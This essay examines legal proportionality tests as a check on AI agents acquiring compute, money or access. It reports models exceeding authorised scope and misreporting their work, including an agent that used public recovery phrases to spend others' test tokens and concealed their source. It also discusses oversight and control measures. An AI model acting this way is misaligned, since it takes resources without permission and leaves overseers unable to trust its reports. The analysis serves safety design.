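# Legal Proportionality Tests as a Limit on AI Agents' Resource Acquisition

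## The proportionality test and an AI agent that wants more resources

Courts in many countries use the proportionality test to assess measures that restrict a right. Judges ask in turn whether the measure pursues a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the harm outweighs the gain. German, Canadian, Israeli and European judges, among others, use some version of the test, and related rules govern self-defence between states, attacks in war and restrictions on trade.

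An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that carries out a task over many steps and chooses most of those steps itself. It may run code, search the web, call other software or pay for a service. Extra processors, a larger budget or a login to another system will often look useful partway through a task. An agent makes an acquisition when it takes or keeps compute (processing power), money or access that it did not have when the task began.

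Proposals for using the proportionality test to limit an AI agent's acquisitions differ mainly over who should apply it. One has the agent reason through the test's stages itself, and another turns the stages into a calculation. Sceptics prefer fixed limits and an outside reviewer, leaving the agent little to weigh.

### The four stages

Möller's *Proportionality* (2012) sets out the form of the test that most theorists accept. In one of his examples, a city bans a demonstration because it might attract counter-demonstrators and end in violence. The ban restricts the right to protest, so the city has to justify it.

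At the first stage, the measure must have a legitimate aim. Protecting people from injury plainly qualifies. Möller adds a point that is useful for machines, which is that courts look for interests that could objectively justify the measure, rather than for the decision-makers' actual motives. In *Smith and Grady v. United Kingdom*, a case about the exclusion of gay people from the British armed forces, he thinks it quite plausible that the policy makers simply wanted to express their homophobia, but that motive had no bearing on whether the policy violated the right to private life. Most aims pass this stage, though Möller would exclude some, including any aim that rests on moral disapproval of homosexuality.

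The next stage is suitability, which requires only that the ban help to at least a small extent. If the counter-demonstrators plan to march through the city whatever happens, and the violence would be just as bad without the original protest, the ban restricts the protesters' right without reducing the violence. On Möller's account, this stage is meant to filter out cases where the right and the aim do not really conflict.

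At the necessity stage, the court asks whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the aim equally well. If extra police and separate routes would keep everyone as safe as a ban would, the ban fails. It also fails if it goes further than needed, for example by covering all demonstrations for a month to prevent trouble at one. The words "equally well" matter because, on a strict reading, a separate route that leaves a slightly higher risk is not an equal alternative. This condition may be harder for a program to check than for a judge.

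A measure reaches balancing, or proportionality in the strict sense, only if it passes the earlier stages. The court then compares the burden on the protesters with the danger that the ban averts. A small chance of scuffles would hardly justify silencing a few thousand people, but a credible threat of killings might. Möller holds that courts ultimately resolve the conflict at this stage and that the earlier stages mostly establish that a real conflict exists. Scholars who follow Ronald Dworkin's theory of rights as trumps object that a right normally defeats a competing interest, so it is misleading to talk of weighing the two.

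### From Prussian police law to constitutional courts

Proportionality began as a restraint on the police in the late nineteenth century, when Prussia's highest administrative court used it to limit the discretion that statutes gave officers. The jurist Fritz Fleiner later wrote that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons, a line German lawyers still quote.

After the Second World War, the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany extended the principle to legislation. Möller reports that most scholars trace the test's origin in constitutional rights law to the court's Pharmacy judgment of 1958. Bavaria let officials refuse a licence for a new pharmacy if existing pharmacies already met local demand and the newcomer would damage their business. The state argued that too much competition would make pharmacies careless with medicines. The court agreed that public health was a weighty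 aim but struck down the restriction, because rules on how pharmacists do their work could deal with the danger without shutting newcomers out of the profession.

Canada's Supreme Court adopted its own version of the proportionality test in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). A federal statute presumed that anyone caught with a narcotic intended to traffic in it unless they proved otherwise. David Oakes was caught with a small quantity of hashish oil. The judges accepted that fighting the drug trade was important enough to justify limits on rights, but they found no rational connection between possessing a small amount and intending to sell it. The presumption failed at this second stage, so the court did not need to weigh its benefits against its harm to rights.

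By the time Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, published *Proportionality: Constitutional Rights and Their Limitations* in 2012, courts on several continents were using the test. Barak's treatise explains balancing more precisely than most judgments do. In his account, judges should weigh the extra benefit a measure brings, compared with not having it, against the extra harm it does to the right. The general importance of the aim is too blunt a standard. Public health is very important, for example, but an eleventh pharmacy in a town may barely help or harm it.

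### Five legal versions compared

Lawyers use "proportionality" for quite different rules. The table compares five of them by the stages they include and whether the reviewer judges the actor on what it knew at the time.

| Version | Legitimate aim | Suitability | Necessity | Balancing | Judged by what was known at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and German law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the EU's court often merges it with necessity | Largely, where the measure rests on a forecast |
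| Canadian law | Yes: a "pressing and substantial" objective | Yes | Yes, with some leeway for the legislature | Yes, though judges often do the weighing earlier | In part: the aim dates from enactment, the evidence may be newer |
| Self-defence between states | Fixed: to repel an armed attack | No separate stage | Yes | Yes, but lawyers dispute what to measure the force against | Disputed |
| Law of war, Additional Protocol I, Article 51(5)(b) | In a separate article on lawful targets | No separate stage | In a separate article on precautions | Yes: harm to civilians must not be "excessive" | Yes |
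| Trade law, "necessary" measures under GATT Article XX | Yes, from a closed list | Yes, as the measure's contribution to the aim | Yes, against reasonably available alternatives | Partly, inside the necessity stage | No: panels use the evidence before them |

EU, German and Canadian judges work through the full sequence. Trade panels come close, but they do not ask whether a state should have settled for less protection, a difference that matters for AI agents. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state restrict imports for listed reasons such as protecting health. The state chooses the level of protection it wants, and another measure counts as an alternative only if it reaches that level.

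The law of war has the narrowest version of the test. Article 51(5)(b) of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Taken alone, the paragraph requires only this weighing of harm against advantage. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes launching such an attack a crime only if the harm would be "clearly" excessive, so an attack can violate the protocol without being a crime under the statute.

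An agent has to decide before it learns how things turn out, so the last column deserves a closer look. "Expected" and "anticipated" place the commander's judgment at the moment of attack. The Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal spelled this out in its *Galić* judgment of 2003: would a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, have expected excessive casualties? That standard forgives honest error without forgiving a failure to look. By analogy, an agent that rented processors without checking whether its own organisation had idle ones could not plead that it knew of no cheaper way. (How consistently people can do this kind of weighing is something that experimenters have put to the test.)

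Courts differ on how much discretion to allow a decision-maker and which evidence to consider. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice described the necessity of force in self-defence as a strict and objective requirement that leaves a state no discretion. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, faults a forecast in legislation only if it was manifestly wrong given the information available when the law passed. In Canada, under *Irwin Toy* (1989), a government may not invent a new purpose for an old law, but it may defend the law with the best evidence available at the hearing. A similar approach would suit agents. A reviewer could judge the decision on what the agent knew or could easily have found out, then use the outcome to decide whether the agent should keep what it took.

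### Why agents take more than a task allots

The general worry is that more resources help with almost any goal. An agent meant to prove theorems and one meant to sell shoes would each probably do better with more computing power and money, so each has some reason to acquire them. Writers on the subject call this idea instrumental convergence, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses it in an essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power.

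Carlsmith thinks that people, himself included, have relied on this idea too loosely. The fact that power would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent will seek it. The agent must also form plans and stick to them, care about results in the world, and have a time horizon long enough for the power to be of use. An agent with a coding task due in ten minutes might in principle benefit from hacking into a large amount of extra compute, but it may not have time to do so. The agent must then prefer its best rogue option to its best permitted one. That preference depends on how good the permitted option already is, what the rogue option would bring if it succeeded, how the agent regards the steps involved, and how likely and how bad failure would be.

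The essay is mostly about superintelligent systems that might seize control from humanity, and its argument is conceptual rather than empirical. Carlsmith doubts that large-scale acquisition would help with the short tasks people usually give agents. His distinction between shaping what an AI system wants (motivation control) and shaping what it can do (option control) still helps to classify the legal test. An agent that sincerely applies a proportionality test to its own conduct is an example of motivation control, while a spending cap that the agent cannot lift is option control. Carlsmith thinks most real safety, among people as well as machines, comes from a mixture of the two.

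### What happened with GPT-6.1 Astra

This became a practical question in 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when that was unsafe. It also describes a trade-off behind the problem, in which OpenAI had to choose between a model that persists when a task gets hard and one that avoids unsafe or unauthorised steps. The disposition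 that makes an agent useful on a long job is close to the one that leads it to seek more resources.

These reports give no rates, and going beyond scope covers far more than acquiring resources. The rates that do exist call for caution, because a clean score on one test of scope evidently does not carry over to another. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the previous model, that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test with difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation.

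OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. In Carlsmith's terms, cutting off that access is option control. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists, among the tests for GPT-6.2, whether agents exceed their permissions in realistic work environments. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety document for the release, which reports that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Such omissions are a problem for any scheme in which a reviewer depends on the agent's account of why it needed more resources.

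In a smaller incident on 26 June 2026, an OpenAI model in internal training was asked to update a crypto trading prototype and deploy it on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network where the currency has little real-world value. Deployment costs a network fee, and OpenAI had supplied no funded wallet. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, recounts that the model first tried to get free test tokens and failed. The rest of the account comes from Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. The model used publicly known recovery phrases, which work much like master passwords, to find 362 addresses it could open, then picked one with enough tokens and spent them. In its reasoning, it described the tokens as "abandoned" and "valueless", and it left their source out of its report on the task. OpenAI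 concluded that the model had substituted its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission.

### From law to agents

To apply the legal test to an agent, someone has to decide what corresponds to each element of the test. The measure is the acquisition, and a useful description of it includes how much the agent acquires, how it does so, and how long it will hold the resource. Keeping a resource, such as a login, after the task ends is a further measure that needs its own justification.

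The aim is the purpose for which the principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts) set the task. Following Möller's remark about motives, a reviewer can ask what the extra resource would objectively contribute to that purpose without first settling whether an AI model has intentions. In the wallet case, deploying the app on a test network was a legitimate aim, and the tokens served it.

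Constitutional law applies the proportionality test to states, and the test fits an AI agent only loosely. A state restricts some people's rights for the public's benefit, and voters can replace the government that did it. An agent acts for one principal, so if it takes processors from another department, its principal gains and people who had no say in the task lose. Self-defence and the law of war are closer analogies than constitutional law, because there too the actor pursues its own side's advantage at others' expense.

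In law, an independent court reviews proportionality, usually after the measure is in force, and the state must justify a restriction once a claimant has shown one. An AI agent's reviewer may be the agent itself, another program or a person, and can prevent an acquisition only by reviewing it beforehand. Speed also matters, because an agent may seek a dozen extra resources in an afternoon, while a constitutional court can spend a year on one statute.

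The interests of principals and third parties, including their control over the agent, take the place of the protected right. An intrusion is any harm that an acquisition does to these interests. Control is included because an agent with more access is harder to watch and to stop, even if it never misuses that access.

Courts normally check that a measure has a basis in law before they consider whether it is proportionate. The European Convention on Human Rights allows interference with private life only "in accordance with the law", and section 1 of the Canadian Charter allows only limits "prescribed by law". A police officer cannot make up for a missing warrant by arguing that the search was gentle and the evidence valuable. For an AI agent, the equivalent first step is to check that it has authorisation. The wallet model skipped this step and went straight to balancing, concluding that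 it could spend the tokens because nobody would miss them. An agent that treats proportionality as a source of permission will make the same mistake with resources that somebody does miss.

### When the test starts

Möller describes proportionality as a test for interference with a *prima facie* right, meaning a right that holds unless something sufficient overrides it. Where there is no interference, there is nothing to justify. So a designer has to say whose interests count. An acquisition can harm at least these:

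- The principal, who pays the bill, answers for what the agent does and may lose the ability to supervise it.
- Colleagues and other users of the same systems, whose jobs wait or stop when the agent occupies shared machines.
- Outsiders, such as the owner of an account the agent enters, or customers whose records a new access right exposes.
- Whoever has to be able to shut the agent down, if the acquisition gives it a way to keep running or to raise its own permissions.

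Some acquisitions harm nobody's interests, such as opening a free account on a public library's catalogue. Others clearly cause harm, such as spending money, occupying machines that people share, opening private data, or gaining powers that outlast the task. The difficult cases lie in between. In the wallet case, the economic damage was almost nothing, but the owner's control over the account was violated when a stranger got in and took part of the money.

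Legal systems have faced this problem too, and Germany's answer is the broadest. In its 1957 *Elfes* judgment, the Constitutional Court read the constitution's guarantee of the free development of one's personality as a general freedom of action, so nearly any restriction needs justification. Judges have since reviewed whether a ban on feeding pigeons and rules about where people may ride horses in the woods were proportionate.

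An equally wide trigger for agents would apply the test to every acquisition that nobody approved beforehand. This avoids the wallet model's flaw of letting the agent's own estimate of harm decide whether the test applies. But if every temporary file server and every software licence needs a four-stage justification, agents will write long justifications for trivial acquisitions, and reviewers will soon approve them without reading. A principal can avoid much of this by granting an allowance in advance, such as a sum of money and a number of processors, and applying the test only to what exceeds it. In law too, consent given beforehand often means that there is no interference to justify. But a principal can consent only for itself, so a manager who approves a large job on a shared cluster has not obtained the agreement of the other departments that use it.

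### Four ways to finish by Friday

A worked example makes the proposals easier to compare. Its figures are invented and tidier than any real agent's estimates would be. An agent must finish a computation by Friday, and success is worth $5,000 to its principal. The agent has four options.

| Option | What the agent uses | Chance of success | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its 4 allotted processors | 80% | $0 |
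| B | 8 more processors from a shared pool, on request | 92% | $400 |
| C | 32 processors rented on the company card | 96% | $3,000 |
| D | An administrator role that its account technically allows; the role displaces other teams' jobs and lasts until somebody revokes it | 97% | $0 |

Option A is not an acquisition, because the agent held those processors when the task began, so the proportionality test does not apply. Option B uses the principal's money and, if the pool is busy, delays other users. The agent has to ask for it, so someone else can refuse. Option C does not affect colleagues but costs the principal $3,000. Whether the principal has already agreed to that cost depends on what it meant by giving the agent access to a payment card, and the same doubt would arise with a human employee.

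Option D is the most likely to succeed and adds nothing to the bill, but it stops other teams' jobs. It also makes it harder to know later what the agent can do, because the role remains after Friday unless a person remembers to remove it. The account technically allows the role, but this is weak evidence that the agent should take it, because administrators often set permissions more loosely than they intend. Under Carlsmith's framework, the agent's incentive to choose D is fairly weak, since B already succeeds 92% of the time and D adds five percentage points. The incentive would be much stronger if the shared pool were full and A were the only alternative.

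## The case for having agents reason through the legal stages

The first proposal leaves the decision with the agent but requires it to fill in a short form before requesting or taking anything beyond its allowance. The agent records which authorisation covers the acquisition, what purpose it serves, how the resource would help, which smaller acquisitions it considered, and who would bear what harm. An agent considering the administrator role in the Friday example would have to write that the role stops other teams' jobs and outlasts the deadline, and that eight pool processors already give a 92% chance of success. A colleague could read that in half a minute and reject the acquisition.

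### What the written stages offer

The main argument is about oversight. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research that uses law to shape the behaviour of AI systems, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) write that legal reason-giving lends decisions legitimacy and partly makes up for the public's limited ability to watch officials, companies and trustees as they decide. In American administrative law, for example, whether an agency's decision is lawful depends on the reasons the agency gave for it.

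An agent's supervisor is in a similar position. Nobody reads ten thousand steps of a log, but a person can check five sentences against an invoice, a job queue and a list of account owners. The model that spent a stranger's test tokens left their source out of its report. A form with a line for the owner would have forced it to either disclose the source or write something false, and a false entry is easier to catch than a missing one. Kolt and colleagues warn that methods for reading the reasons behind an AI system's output, such as monitoring its chain of thought (the text a model writes while it works through a problem), are often unreliable. The form is therefore most useful on the lines that somebody can check against outside facts.

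The order of the questions saves effort because a bad idea that fails early never reaches the harder ones. An agent can usually tell whether the aim is legitimate from the task description, and whether the measure is suitable with a short factual check. Necessity takes more work, because the agent has to find other options and estimate what each would require, and balancing means comparing things that have no common unit. Judges also seem to spend little effort on suitability. *Protecting Rights in the Policy Process* (Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2021) quotes a comparative study which found that the top courts of Germany, Israel, Poland and Canada typically deal with it in a sentence or two. The same study found that many courts do not insist on evidence that a measure works, so some of the saved effort comes from not checking. An agent that wrote "more processors will speed this up"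 would meet the judges' usual standard even if its computation could only run on one processor at a time.

Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan also value the stages for structuring discretion and showing where an argument fails, such as in a badly defined goal or a careless comparison of alternatives. This helps the person reading a refused request, because an agent can act on "the pool had twelve idle processors" but not on "disproportionate."

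Courts also have long experience with the test, which began in police law. That early use is the closest to an agent's situation, because police officers also chose their own means in the field. The former German constitutional judge Dieter Grimm (2007), in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, reports that the courts routinely asked about purpose, suitability and necessity, but about balancing only in some cases. If Grimm is right, the police-law version of the test relied mainly on the questions an agent is most likely to be able to answer from facts.

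Repeated use of a proportionality test can turn open questions into rules. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019) summarises Shlomit Stein's study of a large sample of fair-trial judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, on matters such as anonymous witnesses and trials held without the defendant. She extracted "red lines" that a state usually cannot cross without the court finding a violation, though some discretion remained. An organisation could do the same with its agents' forms. After refusing thirty requests for administrator roles that never expire, it could ban such roles. Some AI researchers already build collections of past decisions to guide models in new cases, as Kolt and colleagues report.

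The obvious weakness is that an agent can fill in the form after deciding, instead of using it to decide. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan see this in government, where legal advisers can justify almost any decision after the fact, which produces "rationalisation rather than reasoning". A language model can do this faster than a lawyer. Their advice on policy-making offers partial protection. They want officials to draw up the alternatives before judging them, use subjective judgment only where evidence runs out, and record it as such. An agent could follow all of that and still write a polished case for what it was going to do anyway. A reviewer would notice only by checking whether the agent's forms ever conclude against the action it proposed.

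### Which kind of borrowing this is

Kolt and colleagues call their field legal alignment and divide it into three pathways. In the first, designers use the content of law as a target, so that an AI system marketing a product refrains from fraud whether or not the law of fraud applies to it. The second borrows methods of legal interpretation and reasoning for situations the rules don't settle. The third copies legal concepts and institutions. Agency law, for example, limits what an agent may do for its principal, sometimes obliges the agent to ask for clarification, and governs how much it may delegate to sub-agents.

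The survey lists proportionality among the ways law resolves conflicts between values but does not assign it to a pathway. An agent that reasons through the stages itself fits best in the second pathway. It fits poorly in the first because the constitutional test binds states, so neither an agent renting processors nor a human contractor would be obeying an existing rule by applying it. If a separate reviewer puts the questions to the agent and can refuse its request, the approach belongs in the third pathway, since designers are then copying the relationship between a government and a court.

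Some pathways require more ability from the agent than others. Kolt and colleagues concede that AI systems cannot yet make the complex moral judgments that reasoning from precedent requires, or reason reliably from principles such as justice and fairness, although they expect improvement. An obligation to ask when authority is unclear requires much less ability. Kolt and colleagues also make a modest claim for legal alignment, describing it as a lower bound that complements other safety methods.

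Their one claim that directly favours the proposal is that developers' documents contain conflicting values with little guidance on how to settle the conflicts, and that law has procedures for this. The point is fair, but the four stages specify only what an agent should compare and in what order, not how heavily to count a colleague's delayed job. Robert Alexy's weight formula, a ratio of harm to gain, is meant to fill that gap.

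### Who the test restrains

Writers on AI often invoke proportionality, but they usually apply it to someone other than the agent. Some apply it to rules about AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and EU law protects those companies by requiring the regulator's demands to be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock et al., 2026), published in *Science*, argues that regulators lack methods for deciding how much evaluation they may proportionately require.

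The EU standard gives regulators some leeway. A demand fails the balancing stage only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit, and regulators have discretion over complex assessments that a court could not easily repeat. That leniency makes sense for a public authority with expert staff and a court that can review its decisions. Applied to an agent, the same wording would allow every acquisition that the agent itself did not judge clearly excessive.

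In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) apply the test to websites that block agents. They argue that if a user may use a service, the user's authorised agent should normally be allowed to use it too, and a platform may restrict that agent only in response to a concrete risk. Evidence of the risk can come from past incidents or safety testing. The restriction must also pass the tests of suitability, necessity and balancing. Server load, fraud and the privacy of third parties are legitimate grounds, but protecting a market position or guarding against speculative scenarios probably is not.

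Here the test protects the agent's user rather than limiting what the agent takes. The list of grounds still transfers quite well, because an agent that asks for a login in case it proves useful is relying on a "what if" too. The paper also gives an example of harm that an agent may never see. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query can generate twenty times the traffic of a human user.

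Proportionality also has a separate use in the decision to deploy AI at all. Under UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, whoever chooses an AI method should justify the choice. The method should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim, not violate human rights, suit the context and rest on sound science. A hospital could meet all these conditions when it installs a scheduling agent, and the agent could still occupy the radiology department's machines later, because the principle covers the hospital's choice of tool but not the agent's later acquisitions, which the hospital never considered.

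None of these works applies the four stages to resources that an agent takes for itself, and none reports a trial that had agents fill in such forms and measured what they took. They support the proposal by analogy, and the analogy is weakest on self-interest, since a regulator gains little personally from an extra evaluation, whereas an agent with a task to finish could use nearly everything it might request.

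### What Anthropic and OpenAI already ask of their models

Two large developers have written their own guidance on these questions, and neither uses a staged test. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it wants its models to apply broad principles to new situations rather than follow specific rules mechanically. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour, but does not want the document to be a rigid legal text. Anthropic would probably expect a rule requiring a four-part form for every request to go wrong in unforeseen cases.

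*Claude's constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic released in January 2026, is strongest on authorisation and balancing. The model should stay within what its principals have asked for and authorised, and should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. When an action might do harm, the model should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. The constitution does not treat suitability and necessity as separate steps in a sequence, so a model could carefully weigh the harm of a large acquisition without considering whether a smaller one would be enough.

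OpenAI's Model Spec starts with a chain of command that, as Kolt and colleagues note, ranks the rules a model must follow, though hard questions remain about which rule or value should come first. The late-2025 text firmly covers the legitimate aim stage, because a model may pursue only goals that its instructions entail, which rules out accumulating compute or credentials for its own sake. On long tasks, the model should keep within an agreed scope, which can include spending limits and points at which it must stop and ask. It should also keep side effects small and prefer reversible steps. The rule on side effects partly covers necessity, but it does not require the model to look for an equally effective alternative. No specific rule covers suitability, and much of the balancing is left to the person who sets the scope or answers the agent's question.

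Both documents would probably rule out Option D, the administrator role, on authorisation alone. So would least privilege, the computer-security rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Option C is harder to judge. Under OpenAI's text, whether the $3,000 is allowed depends on what spending the principal agreed to, while under Anthropic's it depends more on the model's judgment of what the principal would want. The staged form would add only a written comparison with the cheaper pool processors. It is uncertain whether having to write this comparison would make an agent behave better. OpenAI's scope rules did not keep GPT-6.1 Astra within its authorised tasks, and a form would have the same problem, since a model may not do what a written norm requires.

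### How closely judges follow the order

Much of the appeal of the staged test comes from its fixed order. *Proportionality in Action* (2020), edited by Mordechai Kremnitzer, Talya Steiner and Andrej Lang, examines whether courts follow that order. Its contributors coded the result at each stage in a large sample of judgments from the top courts of Canada, Germany, India, Israel, Poland and South Africa.

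Several of the courts do not follow the strict sequence. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, which ran the project, judges sometimes leave a stage undecided, or pass a measure while signalling doubts about it, or carry on after a measure has failed. In most of the countries, a finding of unconstitutionality rested most often on failure at both necessity and balancing. The countries differ in instructive ways:

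- In Canada, most failures occur at the necessity stage, and half the time the court stops there without weighing anything. *R. v. Oakes* ended even earlier, for want of a rational connection, but *Proportionality Analysis by the Canadian Supreme Court* (2020) shows that the judges almost always press on from such an early failure to find a second one at necessity.
- Germany's court puts the vast majority of its failures at balancing. Even in the rare cases that fail earlier, *Proportionality Analysis by the German Federal Constitutional Court* (2020) finds that half continue to the last stage.
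- Israeli measures very commonly fail before the last stage, including at suitability, and *Proportionality Analysis by the Israeli Supreme Court* (2020) traces most invalidations to a combination of flaws.
- Nearly a quarter of the laws that Polish judges struck down had failed the legitimate aim stage, which most theorists treat as a formality, according to *Proportionality Analysis by the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2020).
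- South Africa's court finds many early failures and generally goes on to balancing all the same, as *Proportionality Analysis by the South African Constitutional Court* (2020) reports.

These counts are open to dispute. Petersen (2014), in *Proportionality and the incommensurability challenge*, found that the South African court rarely balances when it overturns a law. He also counted German cases. According to Kremnitzer's summary of *Proportionality: A Critical and Comparative Perspective*, Petersen found that the German court rarely struck down a statute at balancing from 1951 to 1977, and that even from 1979 to 2012 only a third of its invalidations rested on that stage, far short of the vast majority. The studies may have used different samples or classified mixed failures differently, so the exact shares deserve less trust than the broader finding that judges do not simply go through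 the stages in order and stop at the first failure.

Scholars disagree about how judges should use the stages. In *Comparative and Empirical Insights into Judicial Practice*, Kremnitzer, Steiner and Lang (2020) favor an integrated analysis, provided the court engages seriously with every stage and lets findings at one inform the others. Zion (2026) argues that balancing should routinely decide Canadian cases, with the earlier stages reshaped to fit. That might suit a supreme court, but for an agent it would put the most weight on the stage that depends least on checkable facts. Researchers have begun testing how well language models handle balancing in human-rights cases.

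### An agent that stops at the first failure

In the strict version of the test, stopping at the first failed stage never changes the outcome, because a measure that fails any stage is unlawful. *Proportionality in Action* suggests that judges continue past a failed stage partly because balancing looks political, so they like to support it with other failures. An agent has no public standing to protect, so this motive does not apply to it.

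However, there are other reasons to complete the remaining stages after a request fails one. If a request is refused on only one ground, the agent may fix that problem and try again. Suppose it asks for 32 rented processors and fails at necessity because the shared pool has free machines. An hour later the pool is full and the agent resubmits, but nobody has yet considered whether the job is worth $3,000. For large requests, a reviewer would be better off having the analysis of the remaining stages on record from the start.

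Recording only a pass or fail at each stage also loses information. Kremnitzer observes in his summary that when a measure barely passes the first tests, this can be an early sign that it will fail the last. An agent that kept only these results would reach balancing with no record of its earlier doubts, such as whether the extra processors would help at all.

Continuing to the later stages after a measure fails at necessity is risky in a fully holistic analysis, because the failure becomes one consideration among several and a large enough gain could outweigh it. The Canadian practice is safer to copy, since there the later stage adds another failure and does not rescue the measure. An agent could therefore work through every stage for the record while treating any single failure as final.

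A court can leave the suitability stage undecided if it is going to strike the law down at balancing anyway, because failing one stage is enough to invalidate a law. But an agent's plan to acquire a resource must pass every stage, so if the agent leaves one undecided, it has to ask somebody or do without the resource.

There is also reason to doubt that an agent should work in the judges' order. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue that decision-makers should not copy the method of those who review their decisions. A court asks only whether a measure somebody else has already chosen meets a minimum standard, while officials still have several options and should look for the best. The two authors want officials to ask first whether they can solve the problem without infringing any right, then to draw up alternatives that differ in how much they infringe. They also recommend a list of measures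 that are ruled out from the start, which for an agent might include using other people's credentials.

An agent deciding whether to acquire something is in the same position as the officials. It would begin with what it already holds and move to a more intrusive option only after showing that the milder one falls short. In the Friday example, it would first ask whether an 80% chance is good enough for its principal and, if not, request eight pool processors before considering the company card.

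## The case for turning the test into a calculation

An agent that starts from what it already holds must still decide when a bigger gain justifies a bigger intrusion. A written form leaves that judgement to prose. Supporters of a calculation would have someone grade the gain and the intrusion, combine the grades by a fixed rule, and allow the acquisition only if the result passes. A small program outside the agent could apply the rule to a dozen requests in an afternoon. The same grades would always give the same result, and a manager who disliked a result could find the grade that produced it.

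### Options that lose on every count

Part of the legal test is already close to a calculation. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* treats constitutional rights as principles, meaning norms that require people to achieve something as far as the facts and competing norms allow. On that view, suitability and necessity only rule out options that are Pareto-inefficient, where another option does better on some count and no worse on the rest.

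Two German cases show how little weighing this takes. A hunting law required falconers to pass a shooting examination to get a licence. The Constitutional Court found that the examination did nothing for proper falconry, so dropping it would give falconers more freedom without hindering the law's aim. Another law banned sweets made of puffed rice, such as Easter rabbits, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. A compulsory label would protect shoppers just as well and let the makers keep selling them. The Court struck down both laws without having to decide how much a falconer's freedom or a shopper's disappointment is worth.

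Balancing begins when one principle can no longer be better satisfied without damaging another. Under Alexy's Law of Balancing, the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

An agent can run the Pareto check mechanically, but the result depends on which criteria it includes. In the Friday example, if the agent compares only chance of success and extra cost, the check discards every option except the administrator role (D). D costs less than the pool processors (B) or the rented ones (C), costs the same as the original four processors (A), and is more likely to succeed than any of them. If the agent also counts intrusion on other people, D is worst on that criterion, so the check no longer discards the milder options. It doesn't discard D either, because no other option has a 97% chance of success, so all four options remain.

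Part of the trouble is that Alexy's necessity test compares two means on the assumption that the choice between them affects no other principle or goal. Agents will rarely be in that position. C spares colleagues and hurts the budget, while B does a little of each.

The check still rules out plain mistakes. If the computation can use only eight processors, renting 32 only adds cost. If the system can grant the administrator role with an expiry date of Friday evening, a role that lasts until somebody revokes it gives the principal less control without helping the task more, so the agent should drop that option before any weighing. A sufficiency threshold, meaning a level of success fixed in advance, would also let a reviewer treat 92% and 97% as equally good, but Pareto reasoning does not supply one. The rest of the example assumes that no expiring version of the role exists.

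### The weight formula

Alexy devised the weight formula to show that balancing has a structure as well. Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, a draft paper of 2019, explains its parts. With the intrusion on top and the gain underneath, it reads:

Relative weight = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

- I is the intensity of interference. I₁ measures how badly the acquisition harms the protected interest, and I₂ how badly the task would suffer without it. A light interference counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4.
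- A is the abstract weight, the importance of each interest in general, before anyone looks at the case. It uses the same three values, and where both interests matter equally it cancels out.
- R is the reliability of the premises, or how well founded the claims behind the other grades are. It is 1 for claims that are certain, 1/2 for plausible ones and 1/4 for claims that are merely not evidently false.

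A result above 1 means the intrusion outweighs the gain and the measure fails, while a result below 1 means the gain prevails. The grades double at each step because Alexy thinks the force of a principle grows faster than the interference with it. He offers this as a reply to critics who fear balancing weakens rights.

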